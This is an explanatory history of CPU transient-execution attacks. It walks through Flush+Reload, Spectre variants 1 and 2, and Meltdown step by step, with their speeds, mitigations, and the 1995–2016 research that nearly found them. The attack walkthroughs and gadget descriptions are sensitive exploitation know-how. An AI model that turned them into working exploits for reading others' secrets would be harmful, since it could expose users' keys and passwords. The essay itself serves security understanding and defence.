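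Operating systems keep one copy of a library in memory for all the programs that use it, and some virtual-machine systems merge identical pages belonging to different customers. The attacker and the victim can therefore read the same physical line, though neither can change it for the other. On Intel's x86 processors, any program can also use the clflush instruction to remove a given line from every level of the cache. An attack repeats the following steps.

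1. The attacker flushes the line.
2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker reads the line and times the read.

If the victim used the line in the meantime, the read is fast because the data is back in the cache. Otherwise the data has to come from main memory. On recent chips the difference is well over a hundred cycles, so one measurement is usually enough. The attacker's program could run on another core because Intel's shared outer cache at the time held a copy of everything in the inner caches. With Flush+Reload, the attacker in the worked example would flush the eight table entries, run the victim once and find one fast line among seven slow ones. The victim's other data would not interfere, since it lies on different lines.

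Yarom and Falkner tested the technique on GnuPG 1.4.13. About every 2,000 cycles, they checked the cache lines that contained the program's instructions for squaring, multiplying and taking remainders. The order in which the lines became active revealed the digits of the RSA key. From a single signature or decryption they recovered 96.7 percent of the key's bits on average, while Percival had obtained about 60 percent. The attack worked between two ordinary programs and between two virtual machines on the same computer. GnuPG's developers, who had received an early version of the paper, released a fix in July 2013.

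Flush+Reload requires memory that both sides can read, so an attacker can track a victim's use of a shared library but cannot directly monitor the victim's private data. A sender that cooperates with the receiver can get around this limit by using 256 shared cache lines, one for each value of a byte, and reading the line that corresponds to the byte being sent.

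## How Spectre and Meltdown combine speculation with a cache channel

Spectre and Meltdown use transient instructions as the sender on such a channel. The instructions read a secret, use its value to choose one of 256 cache lines, and load that line. The processor then discards their results but leaves the line in the cache, where the attacker finds it by timing. Attacks of this kind are called transient execution attacks, and they need five parts:

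1. The processor runs instructions on a path that it later discards.
2. Instructions on that path can read a secret.
3. They leave a trace that depends on the secret and survives the discard.
4. The attacker can read the trace.
5. The attacker can steer the processor onto the path.

A fast processor runs transient instructions all the time, and most leak nothing useful. In the cycle-by-cycle example of a wrong guess, the processor left the line containing y in the cache. But it would have loaded the same line whatever value y had, so an attacker who found the line would have learned only that the processor had guessed wrong. A loaded value can leak only if it determines the address of another load.

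### A bounds check and one secret byte

An array is a row of values in memory. Before a program reads the entry at a position that someone else has supplied, it should check that the position lies inside the array. Variant 1 of Spectre, also called bounds check bypass, makes the processor run past this check. Kocher and colleagues illustrate it with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 512];
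```

The attacker supplies x, and the program reads entry x of array1, multiplies it by 512, and reads that position in array2. If x is too large, the program skips the second line, so the code is correct as written. The multiplier varies between published versions (256, 512 and 4,096). It must be large enough to give each possible value of the array1 entry its own cache line, and wide spacing also avoids interference from hardware that fetches neighbouring lines in advance.

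Suppose array1 has eight one-byte entries at addresses 1000 to 1007, and array2 starts at address 100,000. The secret is a byte at address 5000, elsewhere in the victim's memory. Its value is 9, as in Kocher and colleagues' illustration.

1. The attacker calls the function several times with values of x from 0 to 7. The check passes each time, so the branch predictor's record for it becomes "in range".
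2. The attacker pushes array1_size and all of array2 out of the cache, for example by reading a large amount of other data. The secret byte is in the cache because the victim has used it recently.
3. The attacker calls the function with x = 4000. The processor needs array1_size for the comparison and has to wait some 200 cycles for it.
4. The predictor supplies "in range". The processor adds 4000 to 1000 and reads address 5000, and the value 9 arrives within a few cycles.
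5. The processor multiplies 9 by 512, which gives 4608, and requests the line at address 104,608 from main memory.
6. The value of array1_size arrives: 8. The processor discards the results of steps 4 and 5, and the function returns as if it had skipped the second line. The request to memory has already gone out, though, and the line still enters the cache.
7. The attacker times reads of array2 at positions 0, 512, 1024 and so on, up to 255 × 512. Only position 4608 is fast, and 4608 divided by 512 is 9.

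With x = 4001, the attacker gets the next byte. The page tables allow the reads in steps 4 and 5 because address 5000 belongs to the victim and the victim's own code reads it, so only the bounds check protected the secret.

Step 7 assumes that the attacker can read array2. If the attacker can't, Prime+Probe will work instead. The attacker can also call the function again with a valid x and time the whole call, which tends to run faster if array1[x] equals the secret.

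Kocher and colleagues published a C program that carries out these steps. It makes five training calls for each call with a bad x. It selects x with arithmetic instead of an "if", since another branch might disturb the prediction, and it times the 256 positions in a scrambled order so that the hardware cannot predict the next read. It repeats the attack on each byte until one value has clearly more fast reads than any other. The program read about 10 KB per second on a Surface Pro 3 tablet with an Intel Core i7-4650U processor. The attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the array reads.

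The demonstration shows that the processor runs past a bounds check. It does not cross a boundary between programs, because the victim and the attacker are parts of the same program.

### Supplying the vulnerable code

To cross a boundary with variant 1, the attacker needs victim code that contains the pattern. Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero who found the attacks independently of the academic groups, had not identified an exploitable example in existing software when he announced his results. He supplied the pattern himself through eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that lets ordinary users submit small programs, for instance to filter network traffic. The kernel verifies each program and then runs it in privileged mode, with bounds checks on its arrays.

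Horn's eBPF program reads past the end of an array, picks one bit of the result, and uses that bit to choose between two locations 128 bytes apart. He delayed the bounds check by having another core keep modifying a counter on the same cache line as the array's length, so the line was usually in that core's cache when the kernel needed it. On an Intel Xeon E5-1650 v3, an ordinary user's program could read kernel memory anywhere in a 4 GB range at about 2,000 bytes per second, after four seconds of preparation. The attack also worked on an AMD PRO A8-9600, but only with the kernel's eBPF compiler enabled, which was off by default.

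Web browsers give attackers a similar opportunity because they compile and run scripts from any page the user visits. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script for Google Chrome that read private memory from the browser process it ran in. JavaScript has no equivalent of the clflush instruction, so the script cleared the cache by reading about 2,000 addresses spaced 4,096 bytes apart. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the script replaced the clock with a second thread that changed a counter in shared memory, the trick Percival had warned of in 2005.

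### Branch target injection

Variant 2 of Spectre exploits indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program looks up as it runs. If that address is not in the cache, the processor predicts it from the branch target buffer, a table of recent destinations. Programs on the same core share this table, and the processor finds a branch's entry using only part of the branch's own address. An attacker's program can therefore make jumps that create a misleading entry for a jump in the victim's program. When the victim reaches that jump, the processor starts running instructions at an address the attacker chose.

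The destination must be code that the victim could legitimately execute. The attacker looks for a gadget, a short sequence of instructions already in the victim's memory that can read a secret and leave a trace. Two instructions are enough. One adds the value at the address in register R1 to register R2, and the other reads memory at the address now in R2. An attacker who controls both registers can use R1 to choose the secret and R2 to choose which cache lines its possible values correspond to. Attackers often control registers because programs tend to call functions while the registers still hold data from outside. The gadget need not come from the victim's own source code, because even a simple Windows program has several megabytes of shared library code in memory.

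Kocher and colleagues tested this on a Windows program that repeatedly combined a secret key with data from a file, computed a hash of the two, and called the system function Sleep. Two registers happened to contain file data during the call. The researchers found a gadget in ntdll.dll, a standard Windows library. The attacking program then altered its private copy of the jump at the start of Sleep so that it led to the gadget, and called Sleep repeatedly. This changed the processor's predictions for the victim without changing the victim's memory, and the attack was able to read that memory.

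The hard part of variant 2 is redirecting the processor's speculation. Horn's first attempts to redirect the kernel on the Xeon succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. In a test where the attacking and victim programs had made the same recent jumps, the success rate rose above 99 percent. He worked out from further experiments that the chip's predictor for indirect calls also uses a compressed record of the last 29 branches taken, so the attacker has to imitate that record.

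Horn then attacked a host machine from inside a virtual machine, as a cloud company's customer might. His program had administrator rights in its own virtual machine but no access to the host. It redirected the host's kernel to the eBPF interpreter, which a virtual machine has no legitimate way to call, and gave the interpreter instructions that the kernel had never verified. The program read the host's kernel memory at about 1,500 bytes per second. On a machine with 64 GB of memory, it first needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation, mostly to locate what it needed in memory. Horn had tailored the program to one version of the Debian kernel.

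### Reading forbidden memory with Meltdown

Meltdown, which Horn's announcement lists as variant 3, needs no victim program. The attacker's own code reads kernel memory directly, using the fact that some processors pass a forbidden value to later instructions before they raise the exception. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, break the attack into three steps:

1. The attacker's program loads a byte from a kernel address.
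2. Before that load retires, transient instructions multiply the byte by 4,096 and read the corresponding position in an array that belongs to the attacker.
3. The processor raises the exception and discards the results. The attacker then uses Flush+Reload on the array to find which of its 256 blocks is in the cache.

In their test of the cache channel, with a known value of 84, only block 84 was fast.

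In step 2, the second read must start before the first load retires and the processor acts on the exception. If the attacker loses this race, the register often contains 0 instead of the secret. The attack therefore retries whenever it reads a 0, and concludes that the byte is 0 only if no block becomes fast to read.

The exception would normally end the attacker's program, but the attacker can prevent this from stopping the attack. The program can start a child process, let the child crash, and examine the cache from the parent. It can also install a handler that catches the exception. On newer Intel chips the fastest method is TSX, a feature that groups instructions into a transaction and, if one of them fails, cancels the whole group without raising an exception.

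Because Linux mapped all physical memory into the kernel's part of each address space, a program that could read kernel memory could also read other programs' data. Lipp and colleagues recovered passwords from Firefox's password manager. They also read kernel memory on Windows 10 and data from other containers. Containers are isolated environments that share one kernel, and some cheaper hosting companies use them to separate customers. Linux could place its map of physical memory at a random address, but on a machine with 8 GB of memory an attacker needed at most 128 tries to find it.

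### Which parts differ

| Part | Spectre variant 1 | Spectre variant 2 | Meltdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded path | Code after a wrongly predicted check | Code at a wrongly predicted jump destination | Code after a load that causes an exception |
| Access to the secret | The victim's own permissions | The victim's own permissions | The processor passes on a forbidden value |
| Surviving trace | A cache line chosen by the secret | A cache line chosen by the secret | A cache line chosen by the secret |
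| Reading the trace | Timing | Timing | Timing |
| Steering | Valid inputs, then an invalid one | The attacker's own jumps train a shared predictor | The attacker writes the code |

The two Spectre variants differ in how they produce the wrong path and how they steer the processor onto it. Meltdown differs from both in these respects and in how it reaches the secret. All three use the previous decade's cache techniques essentially unchanged. In Meltdown, the attacker controls both the sender and the receiver, so the cache is a covert channel in the strict sense. In Spectre, the victim is the sender, but the attacker has considerable control over what it sends.

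An attacker can also carry out Meltdown by placing the forbidden load behind a branch that the processor will mispredict, so that the processor discards the load before it can raise an exception. This is still Meltdown, because the code reads memory that it has no permission to read. Spectre would work even on a processor that never let transient instructions in user programs access kernel memory.

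### Processors and speeds

Kocher and colleagues observed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors (Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake), on AMD's Ryzen, and on several ARM-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. Horn confirmed the basic effect of variant 1 on his Intel Xeon, on two older AMD designs, and on the ARM Cortex-A57 in a Nexus 5X phone, though on the phone he tested only reads within a single process.

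Lipp and colleagues reproduced Meltdown on nine Intel processors, two of them in machines rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean. They could not read kernel memory on AMD or ARM chips, although those chips also ran instructions after an illegal access. They suggested that a faster version might succeed. AMD's processors proved immune, but the team later got the attack to work on a Samsung phone with cores that Samsung designed itself.

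| Demonstration | Processor | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 within one C program (Kocher and colleagues) | Intel Core i7-4650U | about 10 KB/s |
| Variant 1 in JavaScript (Kocher and colleagues) | not stated | none given |
| Variant 1 from a user program to the kernel (Horn) | Intel Xeon E5-1650 v3 | about 2,000 bytes/s |
| Variant 2 between Windows programs (Kocher and colleagues) | mainly Intel Core i7-4650U | none given |
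| Variant 2 from a virtual machine to its host (Horn) | Intel Xeon E5-1650 v3 | about 1,500 bytes/s |
| Meltdown with an exception handler (Lipp and colleagues) | Intel Core i7-6700K | 123 KB/s |
| Meltdown with TSX (Lipp and colleagues) | Intel Core i7-6700K | 503 KB/s |

These figures come from the first publications in January 2018 and apply only to the settings in the table. For example, the 10 KB per second for Spectre comes from the C program, not the browser attack.

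The 503 KB per second for Meltdown is best read as an upper limit. Lipp and colleagues measured it by leaking 12 MB of known values from kernel memory, with an error rate of 0.02 percent. Horn believed that his version worked only on data already in the innermost cache. Later tests by the Meltdown team suggest that the data's location matters a great deal. On the same i7-6700K, the speed fell to about 12 KB per second for data in the outer cache. For data only in main memory, it was below 10 bytes per second on most machines until the team found ways to bring the data into the cache first, which raised it to about 3 KB per second.

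Even the slow attacks were fast enough to steal keys. Copying 8 GB of memory would take about four and a half hours at 503 KB per second and about two months at 1,500 bytes per second. But a 2,048-bit number, a common size for an RSA key, occupies only 256 bytes. Horn's attack from a virtual machine could read them in under a fifth of a second, once the setup was complete and the attacker knew their location.

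### Cache attacks without transient instructions

The 2005 cache attacks on AES had several of the same parts, including a trace in the cache that depended on the secret. But the table lookups that leak the key are an ordinary part of the program, and the processor retires every one of them, so these are not transient execution attacks. A machine with a cache would leak in the same way even if it ran one instruction at a time, without speculation.

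Those attacks could not leak a password or document that was merely stored in memory, but a transient execution attack can, because the attacker supplies a load whose address depends on the secret or finds one elsewhere in memory.

Constant-time code is not enough to prevent this. Kocher and colleagues point out that such defences do not account for instructions the processor executes speculatively. A routine that never uses its key as an address is still exposed if a wrong prediction sends the processor to a gadget that uses it that way.

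A transient execution attack can leak data through channels other than the cache. On a processor whose multiplications vary in duration, a transient multiplication could delay a later one by an amount that depends on the secret. Kocher and colleagues had not built this attack, but they listed several such possibilities to warn designers against protecting only the cache. Even if a processor kept speculatively loaded data in a separate buffer until the load retired, the time the load took could still affect other operations and reveal something about its address.

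### Attacks on processors that met their specifications

In statements that Horn published with his findings, Intel denied that the attacks meant a processor was "working outside its intended functional specification", and Arm described speculation as "working as intended". These claims are easy to accept for Spectre, because the victim has permission to read everything that leaks.

Meltdown is the harder case because the attacker's program does not have permission to read the data. But Lipp and colleagues agree that no security problem arises at the architectural level. Under the heading "Implicit Caching", Intel's manual warned programmers that data could enter the cache even if the program never accessed it in the normal sequence, and gave branch prediction as one of the reasons. The warning covered the P6 family, which began with the Pentium Pro, and later processors.

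The vendors were therefore right about the text of their specifications, but this is a weak defence of Meltdown. Processor makers had also recommended the permission bit in the page tables for separating user programs from the kernel, and operating systems relied on it. A customer could reasonably have taken this to mean that kernel data would stay secret, although the specification guaranteed only that a forbidden load would fail. Kocher and colleagues consider Spectre a symptom of the same gap. They argue that architectures guarantee too little for anyone to write secure software, so programmers have to guess what a chip will keep private.

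### Closing Meltdown and containing Spectre

Operating systems could stop Meltdown with page-table isolation, which removes almost all of the kernel's addresses from a program's page tables. The processor switches to a separate set of tables when it enters the kernel. A transient load from a kernel address in the program then has no valid translation, so it cannot read a secret to pass on. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts, this defence predates Meltdown. Its developers called it KAISER and designed it to stop attackers from discovering where the kernel was in memory.

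Lipp and colleagues confirmed that KAISER stopped their attack. The design of x86 processors still requires a few kilobytes of kernel memory to remain visible. This memory contains no passwords or keys, but it may contain addresses that help an attacker locate the rest of the kernel. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) describes the main overhead, an additional switch of page tables on every entry to the kernel and every return from it. However, KAISER changed only the operating system and protected every program on the machine without requiring changes to any of them.

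Page-table isolation does not stop Spectre, because the victim reads memory that its own page tables must include. Turning off speculation would stop both variants, but it would severely slow the processor.

To defend against variant 1, programmers can follow a bounds check with a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of the check before it continues. On x86 processors the lfence instruction has this effect in practice. When Kocher and colleagues wrote their paper, the specification of lfence did not guarantee this, but Intel's engineers told them that Intel would revise the definition. A compiler could insert a barrier on both paths out of every branch, but this would slow programs down drastically. Inserting barriers only where they are necessary requires finding every dangerous branch, including those in code that doesn't handle secrets, because an attacker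 can use any code in the same process.

Barriers after bounds checks do not protect indirect branches, so Google's engineers devised the retpoline for variant 2. It replaces an indirect branch with a return instruction. Processors predict returns with a separate mechanism, and the retpoline steers this prediction into a harmless endless loop, where the processor waits until it has determined the real destination. Some Intel processors could fall back on the branch target buffer even for returns, so Intel also had to update their internal control code. Both barriers and retpolines require developers to recompile their software, but no one maintains many of the older programs anymore.

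Researchers soon found attacks that used other predictors. Kocher and colleagues had expected the early countermeasures to be temporary. Processor makers did not document the relevant behaviour, so programmers could not know whether a piece of code was safe on all existing chips, let alone future ones.

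## Work that came close between 1995 and 2016

Nine works published between 1995 and 2016 each contain at least one of the five parts of a transient execution attack, and the closest contain several. By the end of 2016, four of the parts had appeared, but nobody had shown that instructions on a discarded path could read data the attacker had no permission to see.

### A warning about hardware in 1995

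In May 1995, about six months before Intel released the Pentium Pro, *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* assessed Intel's chips as a foundation for secure systems. Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) did the work for a US National Security Agency programme that evaluated commercial products for government use. They argued that evaluators examined hardware protection mechanisms much less closely than software ones, and that this was becoming harder to justify as chips grew more complex.

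To support the argument, they collected 102 reports of flaws in the 386, the 486 and the Pentium. According to *Re: trusting the processor chip*, Christian's summary for the Cypherpunks mailing list, eight were major security flaws and nine allowed denial of service, meaning that a program could stop the machine from working. In one version of the 386, for example, the processor checked permissions for only three bytes of a four-byte access, so a program could reach an input/output address that the kernel had closed to it.

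In these cases the chip departed from its published architecture. Sibert and his co-authors also discussed the cache in chips that worked correctly. In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange (2018), they warn that "cache hits and misses can be detected strictly from instruction timing", and add that closing this covert channel would require extra cache flushes and could make the cache considerably less efficient.

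Digital's engineers had described the same cache channel for the VAX in 1990. It lets an attacker read a trace left in the cache, but it supplies none of the other parts of Spectre and Meltdown. The chips in the flaw reports ran instructions in program order, so tests on them could not have exposed a weakness in out-of-order execution. The journal version, *An analysis of the Intel 80×86 security architecture and implementations* (1996), had almost the same abstract, although the Pentium Pro had been on sale for half a year when it came out.

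The general advice was right, but it would have shown a reader only where to look. Christian enjoyed the paper and noticed that the Pentium's new cycle counter might help one program attack RSA in another, but ranked such attacks "a bit down on the list of best cost/effort ratios".

### Speculation as a covert channel on Itanium

Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, dates the next advance to Percival's 2005 work. In her view, he identified "the essential constituents" of the later attacks when he considered the risks of combining speculative execution with hyperthreading, caches and prefetching. This seems too generous, because Percival discussed these features without showing how they could be combined in such an attack. His spy process recorded which cache sets an RSA program used, and the attack did not need any of those accesses to be speculative.

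In 2006 Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee of Princeton University did name speculation as the source of a covert channel. Their example was Intel's Itanium, which runs instructions in program order and leaves much of the guessing to the compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions. To hide the wait for memory, the compiler can move a load to a point before the branch that decides whether the program needs it. It marks the load as speculative, and the following happens if the load fails:

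1. The processor defers the exception. It sets a flag on the destination register, called NaT for "not a thing".
2. If later instructions use that register, the processor sets the flag on their results too.
3. If the program turns out to need the value, a check instruction finds the flag and jumps to code that repeats the load in the ordinary way. Otherwise the program ignores the register.

Page faults are normally invisible to a program, but the flag reveals some of them. A sender can signal by affecting which of a receiver's speculative loads fail, for instance by displacing address translations from the buffer that both programs use. The receiver then checks its flags and needs no clock. The TENEX password attack also relied on the system reporting an event that it should have hidden.

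Wang and Lee estimated that the channel could carry about 200 kilobits per second. This is 2,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for "high" bandwidth, but about a sixteenth of Percival's estimate for his channel through the innermost cache.

This mechanism differs from Spectre, although both are called speculative. Itanium's speculative load is an instruction in the program as written, and it retires like any other. The flag is part of the published architecture, so the processor has nothing to discard and leaves no hidden trace. The flag records only that a load failed, not the value in memory. The sender must also know the secret already and transmit it deliberately.

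Someone who took Wang and Lee's channel as a model would have looked for other architecturally visible side effects of speculation. x86 processors have none, because the reorder buffer is designed to prevent them.

### Branch predictors and RSA keys

Onur Acıiçmez, Çetin Kaya Koç and Jean-Pierre Seifert attacked RSA through the branch predictor in a series of papers in 2006 and 2007. The usual RSA calculation branches once per bit of the key to decide whether to multiply.

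In their best-known attack, a spy process runs next to the RSA program on a hyperthreaded Pentium 4, where the two share a branch target buffer. The spy keeps the buffer full of its own branches and times them. When the RSA program takes its branch, the processor records the destination in the buffer, replacing one of the spy's entries. This slows the spy's next pass, which reveals that the RSA program took the branch. The team reported that the spy recovered 508 of the 512 bits of an exponent during a single signature. Percival had needed further calculation to get from 310 bits to the full key.

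A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the attack, *New Timing Attack Against RSA* (2006), objected that the researchers had modified OpenSSL to make it vulnerable. Recent versions already used a fixed sequence of operations. If the objection is correct, the attack was less of a threat to real servers at the time, but it still showed that one program can observe another's branches through the branch predictor.

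These experiments also steered the processor's guesses in a crude way. In one version of the attack, the spy removed the victim's entries from the buffer, so the processor had no record of the branch and guessed that the program would not take it. When the guess was wrong, the processor started down a path the program did not follow, and the researchers measured the resulting delay to learn which way the branch had gone. They treated the wrong path only as lost time and did not examine which memory the processor touched on it.

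Most of the remedies in the comments on Schneier's post addressed the risk that a branch predictor would reveal a program's secret decisions. Several readers proposed code without branches that depend on the key, and another suggested turning off branch prediction while encryption runs. But the branch in Spectre variant 1 is a bounds check whose outcome is not secret, so a programmer removing every key-dependent branch would have had no reason to change it.

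### Finding the kernel by timing forbidden reads

Researchers came closer to Meltdown while working on a different problem. Many attacks on a kernel start from a programming error that lets an ordinary program overwrite some of the kernel's memory or redirect its jumps. To exploit the error, the attacker needs the address of something useful in the kernel. Kernel address space layout randomisation, or KASLR, makes this harder by loading the kernel at a different address each time the machine starts. Apple adopted it in 2012 and Linux in 2014. On Windows, an attacker who guessed the address had a 1 in 8,192 chance of being right, and a wrong guess would usually crash the machine.

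KASLR hid the kernel at one of only 8,192 possible locations, so an attacker needed to learn just 13 bits to find it. A leak much too crude to reveal passwords could therefore defeat KASLR.

In 2013 Hund, Willems and Holz, in *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR*, found several such leaks. One of them uses two exceptions in a row:

1. The attacker's program reads an address in the kernel's range. The processor looks it up in the page tables, sees that the program lacks permission and raises an exception, which the program catches.
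2. The program reads the same address again and times how long the second exception takes.
3. If the kernel has a page at that address, the processor has kept the translation from the first attempt, and the second exception comes sooner. If there is no page, the processor has to search the page tables again.

The attacker repeats these steps across the kernel's address range to map its layout. A full scan of 32-bit Windows 7 took between 17 and 73 seconds. The measurements were noisy because each included the time the operating system spent handling the exception.

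In this attack, a read that the processor refused still left a trace that the attacker could measure. The trace depended on whether a page existed, not on what the page contained.

In 2016, Yeongjin Jang, Sangho Lee and Taesoo Kim of the Georgia Institute of Technology removed most of the timing noise. They put the forbidden read inside a TSX transaction, so a failed read did not involve the kernel. The time until the program regained control showed whether the page existed. They located the kernel on Windows, Linux and OS X in under a second, with almost perfect accuracy.

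The fastest version of Meltdown starts exactly as the attack by Jang and his colleagues does, and adds only an array read that depends on the forbidden value. Their attack already had the forbidden read, a way to keep running after it and a precise clock. They had designed it to find where the kernel was in memory, so they didn't need the value at the address.

### The prefetch attack and its mistaken explanation

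Gruss, Maurice, Fogh, Lipp and Mangard attacked KASLR in 2016 with prefetch instructions, which programs use to load data into the cache early. A prefetch is only a hint to the processor, so it does not raise an exception even when given a kernel address. They found that the time a prefetch takes depends on how far the processor gets through the page tables, so the timing again reveals the kernel's layout.

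Their other method seemed to bring kernel memory into the cache. It relied on Linux giving each piece of physical memory a second address in the kernel's own map. The attacker flushes a line of its own memory from the cache, prefetches a kernel address that may refer to the same physical location, and times a read of its own line. A fast read means the two addresses refer to the same location. The team demonstrated their attacks on Intel and ARM processors and on machines rented from Amazon, and used them in a working exploit against Windows 10. They also proposed separating the kernel's address space from the user's, which they estimated would reduce performance by 0.06 to 5.09 percent. KAISER, which later stopped Meltdown, built on this idea.

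In 2020 Martin Schwarzl, Gruss and two colleagues showed that speculative execution in the kernel had loaded the cached line, not the prefetch instruction as originally explained. The attacking program also made system calls, and the address it was testing was still in a register when the kernel took over. The processor sometimes mispredicted an indirect branch in the kernel and, on the wrong path, read memory at the address in that register.

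The 2016 experiment had produced a Spectre effect. Transient instructions in the kernel loaded a cache line chosen by an unprivileged program, and the researchers detected it with Flush+Reload. They reported the observation correctly but attributed it to the instruction they were studying. Since the attack worked, they had little reason to look for a different cause.

### Collisions between user and kernel branches

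Also in 2016, Dmitry Evtyushkin, Dmitry Ponomarev and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh used the branch target buffer to locate the kernel in memory. Because the buffer ignores part of each branch's address, a branch in an ordinary program can share an entry with one in the kernel. Their program runs a branch to fill an entry, makes a system call, and then runs the branch again. If the second run is slow, a kernel branch has overwritten the entry, and the attacker can calculate part of that branch's address from the address of its own. On an Intel Haswell processor running Linux, the attack found the kernel in about 60 milliseconds.

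Spectre variant 2 uses the same collision in reverse order. In the KASLR attack, the attacker's branch runs after the kernel's, and the time it takes reveals where the kernel's branch is. In variant 2, the attacker's branch runs first, and the kernel then follows a prediction based on it. Evtyushkin and his colleagues had shown that the attacker's program and the kernel share branch predictor entries, which lets an attacker steer the kernel's predictions, but they used this sharing to measure their own program's delay.

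Anders Fogh, who co-wrote the prefetch paper, discusses this work in a retrospective on his blog, cyber.wtf. Felix Wilhelm extended the collision attack to hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Fogh believes Horn named Wilhelm's post as an inspiration.

### Internal state that software could not clear

The latest near miss, *Do Hardware Cache Flushing Operations Actually Meet Our Expectations?* (Ge, Yarom and Heiser, December 2016), tested whether an operating system could close covert channels by clearing a core's internal state whenever it switches programs, however much this slowed the system. The tests used seL4, a very small kernel whose developers had proved that programs could not leak data through its storage, so any remaining leak had to involve timing.

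A sender and a receiver took turns of one millisecond on the same core, and the sender transmitted one symbol per turn. The researchers measured how many bits the receiver could learn from each symbol, first without any defence and then with every flush and switch that the processor offered. These are the results for two Intel designs:

| Channel | Sandy Bridge, undefended | Sandy Bridge, defended | Haswell, undefended | Haswell, defended |
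|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache | 4.0 | 0.038 | 4.1 | 0.083 |
| Instruction cache | 3.7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Address translations | 3.2 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.37 |
| Branch prediction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

To check that the smaller figures were more than noise, they shuffled the received symbols 1,000 times and calculated the capacity of each shuffled set. Every defended channel in the table had a higher capacity than any of its shuffled versions. Measurable channels also remained on the two ARM processors they tested.

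Some of the results surprised Ge and colleagues. Flushing the address translations hardly affected the channel named after them, whereas flushing the caches removed most of it. The branch-prediction channel did not shrink at all, because Intel provided no instruction for clearing the predictor. At 500 symbols per second, it carried 500 bits per second, five times the Orange Book's threshold for "high". The team concluded that programs could not share a core securely on these processors, no matter how much performance was sacrificed. Some state evidently survived the flushes in the other channels too, but the team wrote that "we do not know what this state is".

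The branch-prediction test comes close to Spectre. The sender and the receiver each run a copy of the same code at the same virtual address. The code contains a branch that can skip 256 instructions that do nothing. The receiver always skips them. To send a 1, the sender repeatedly runs its copy without skipping them, which trains the predictor to predict no skip. When the receiver next runs, the processor wrongly predicts that it will not skip, and starts on the 256 instructions before correcting itself. On Sandy Bridge, this raised the receiver's median time from 36 cycles to 60.

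One program had therefore steered another onto a path that the second program never takes. If the researchers had put a load among the 256 instructions, it could have left a line in the cache. They used instructions that do nothing because these were ideal for measuring a delay. In their introduction to branch prediction, they also noted that the processor rolls back speculative execution after a wrong guess. Yarom later co-wrote *Spectre Attacks*.

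### Who held the pieces

By the end of 2016, researchers knew that the processor did more of a forbidden read than it needed to, and that branch prediction leaked information. Some, including Fogh, were looking for further channels in the pipeline. In a retrospective on cyber.wtf, Fogh compares processor research to mapping unexplored country and describes Meltdown at that point as a "single blind spot on the map", surrounded by what was already known.

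Fogh's map of earlier papers is useful, but he drew it after he knew where the gap in the research was, and he accepts that other people would choose different papers. At the time, the same papers also suggested other work. A reader of the KASLR attacks could try to hide the kernel better, and a reader of Ge and colleagues could ask Intel for an instruction that clears the predictor. Fogh says that most researchers probably did not believe there was a bug in the gap.

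Meltdown also depended on a fact that the earlier work had not established. Only some processors pass a forbidden value to later instructions, and the KASLR attacks could not show which ones do, because they measured only whether a page existed. Finding out required trying to read the value. Jang's program needed only a small addition to do this, so his paper could have led a reader to the right experiment, but it gave little reason to expect the experiment to succeed.

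The claim is much stronger for Spectre variant 1, which does not depend on a lapse in permission checks. Architects knew that processors ran loads past unresolved branches and that cancelled loads could leave lines in the cache, since runahead execution relied on this. From 2005, cryptographers had practical ways to detect those lines. In principle, one person with both kinds of knowledge could have worked out the attack on paper, but none of the security studies from these years combined the two.

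Randal argues that Spectre and Meltdown are primarily fault attacks, in which the attacker first makes the processor do something wrong, by causing an exception or a false prediction, and then collects the result through a side channel. The predictor studies caused many false predictions, but only to measure the delay. To get from there to Spectre, a reader had to ask what a victim program would do on a wrongly predicted path, instead of what its branches revealed.

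The closest works helped some researchers discover Meltdown and Spectre. Gruss and Lipp went from the prefetch attack to Meltdown, and Yarom went from the predictor tests to Spectre. But these researchers had run the experiments themselves, and the prefetch team had seen a Spectre effect in 2016 without recognising it. A reader with only the published papers would have had less information.

In the table below, "unused" means the experiment caused wrong-path execution but the researchers used only the resulting delay, and "unnoticed" means they attributed the effect to something else.

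| Work | Discarded path | Secret read on that path | Trace left by that path | Attacker can read a trace | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibert and colleagues, 1995 | no | no | no | yes, cache timing (described only) | no |
| Percival, 2005 | no | no | no | yes, cache timing | no |
| Wang and Lee, 2006 | no | no | no, an official flag | yes, by checking the flag | no |
| Acıiçmez, Koç and Seifert, 2006–2007 | unused | no | no | yes, predictor timing | partly, by removing predictor entries |
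| Hund and colleagues, 2013 | yes, a refused kernel read | kernel layout only | a stored address translation | yes, exception timing | yes, the attacker's own code |
| Jang, Lee and Kim, 2016 | yes, a refused kernel read | kernel layout only | a stored address translation | yes, transaction timing | yes, the attacker's own code |
| Gruss and colleagues, 2016 | unnoticed | kernel layout only | a cache line | yes, Flush+Reload | unnoticed |
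| Evtyushkin and colleagues, 2016 | unused | no | no | yes, predictor timing | partly, through shared predictor entries |
| Ge and colleagues, 2016 | unused | no | no | yes, predictor and cache timing | yes, between cooperating programs |

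## The discoveries of 2017 and the length of the delay

In 2017, five researchers or teams worked on the part that was still missing, reading a secret on a path the processor later discards. Four succeeded, and Anders Fogh came within one step. They had different starting points, but some had read the others' work or talked to them, which affects estimates of how long the attacks had been within reach.

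### Anders Fogh's negative result

Fogh analysed malware and investigated break-ins for clients of G DATA Advanced Analytics, a security consultancy, and did most of his processor research after hours. In 2016, after presenting the prefetch attack with Gruss, he began looking for covert channels in the pipeline, the stages through which a processor takes each instruction. The search frustrated him so much that he automated it and called the result Covert Shotgun. By the end of the year, after several conversations with the researchers at Graz University of Technology, he had started to believe that an ordinary program might be able to read kernel memory, though he had no idea how.

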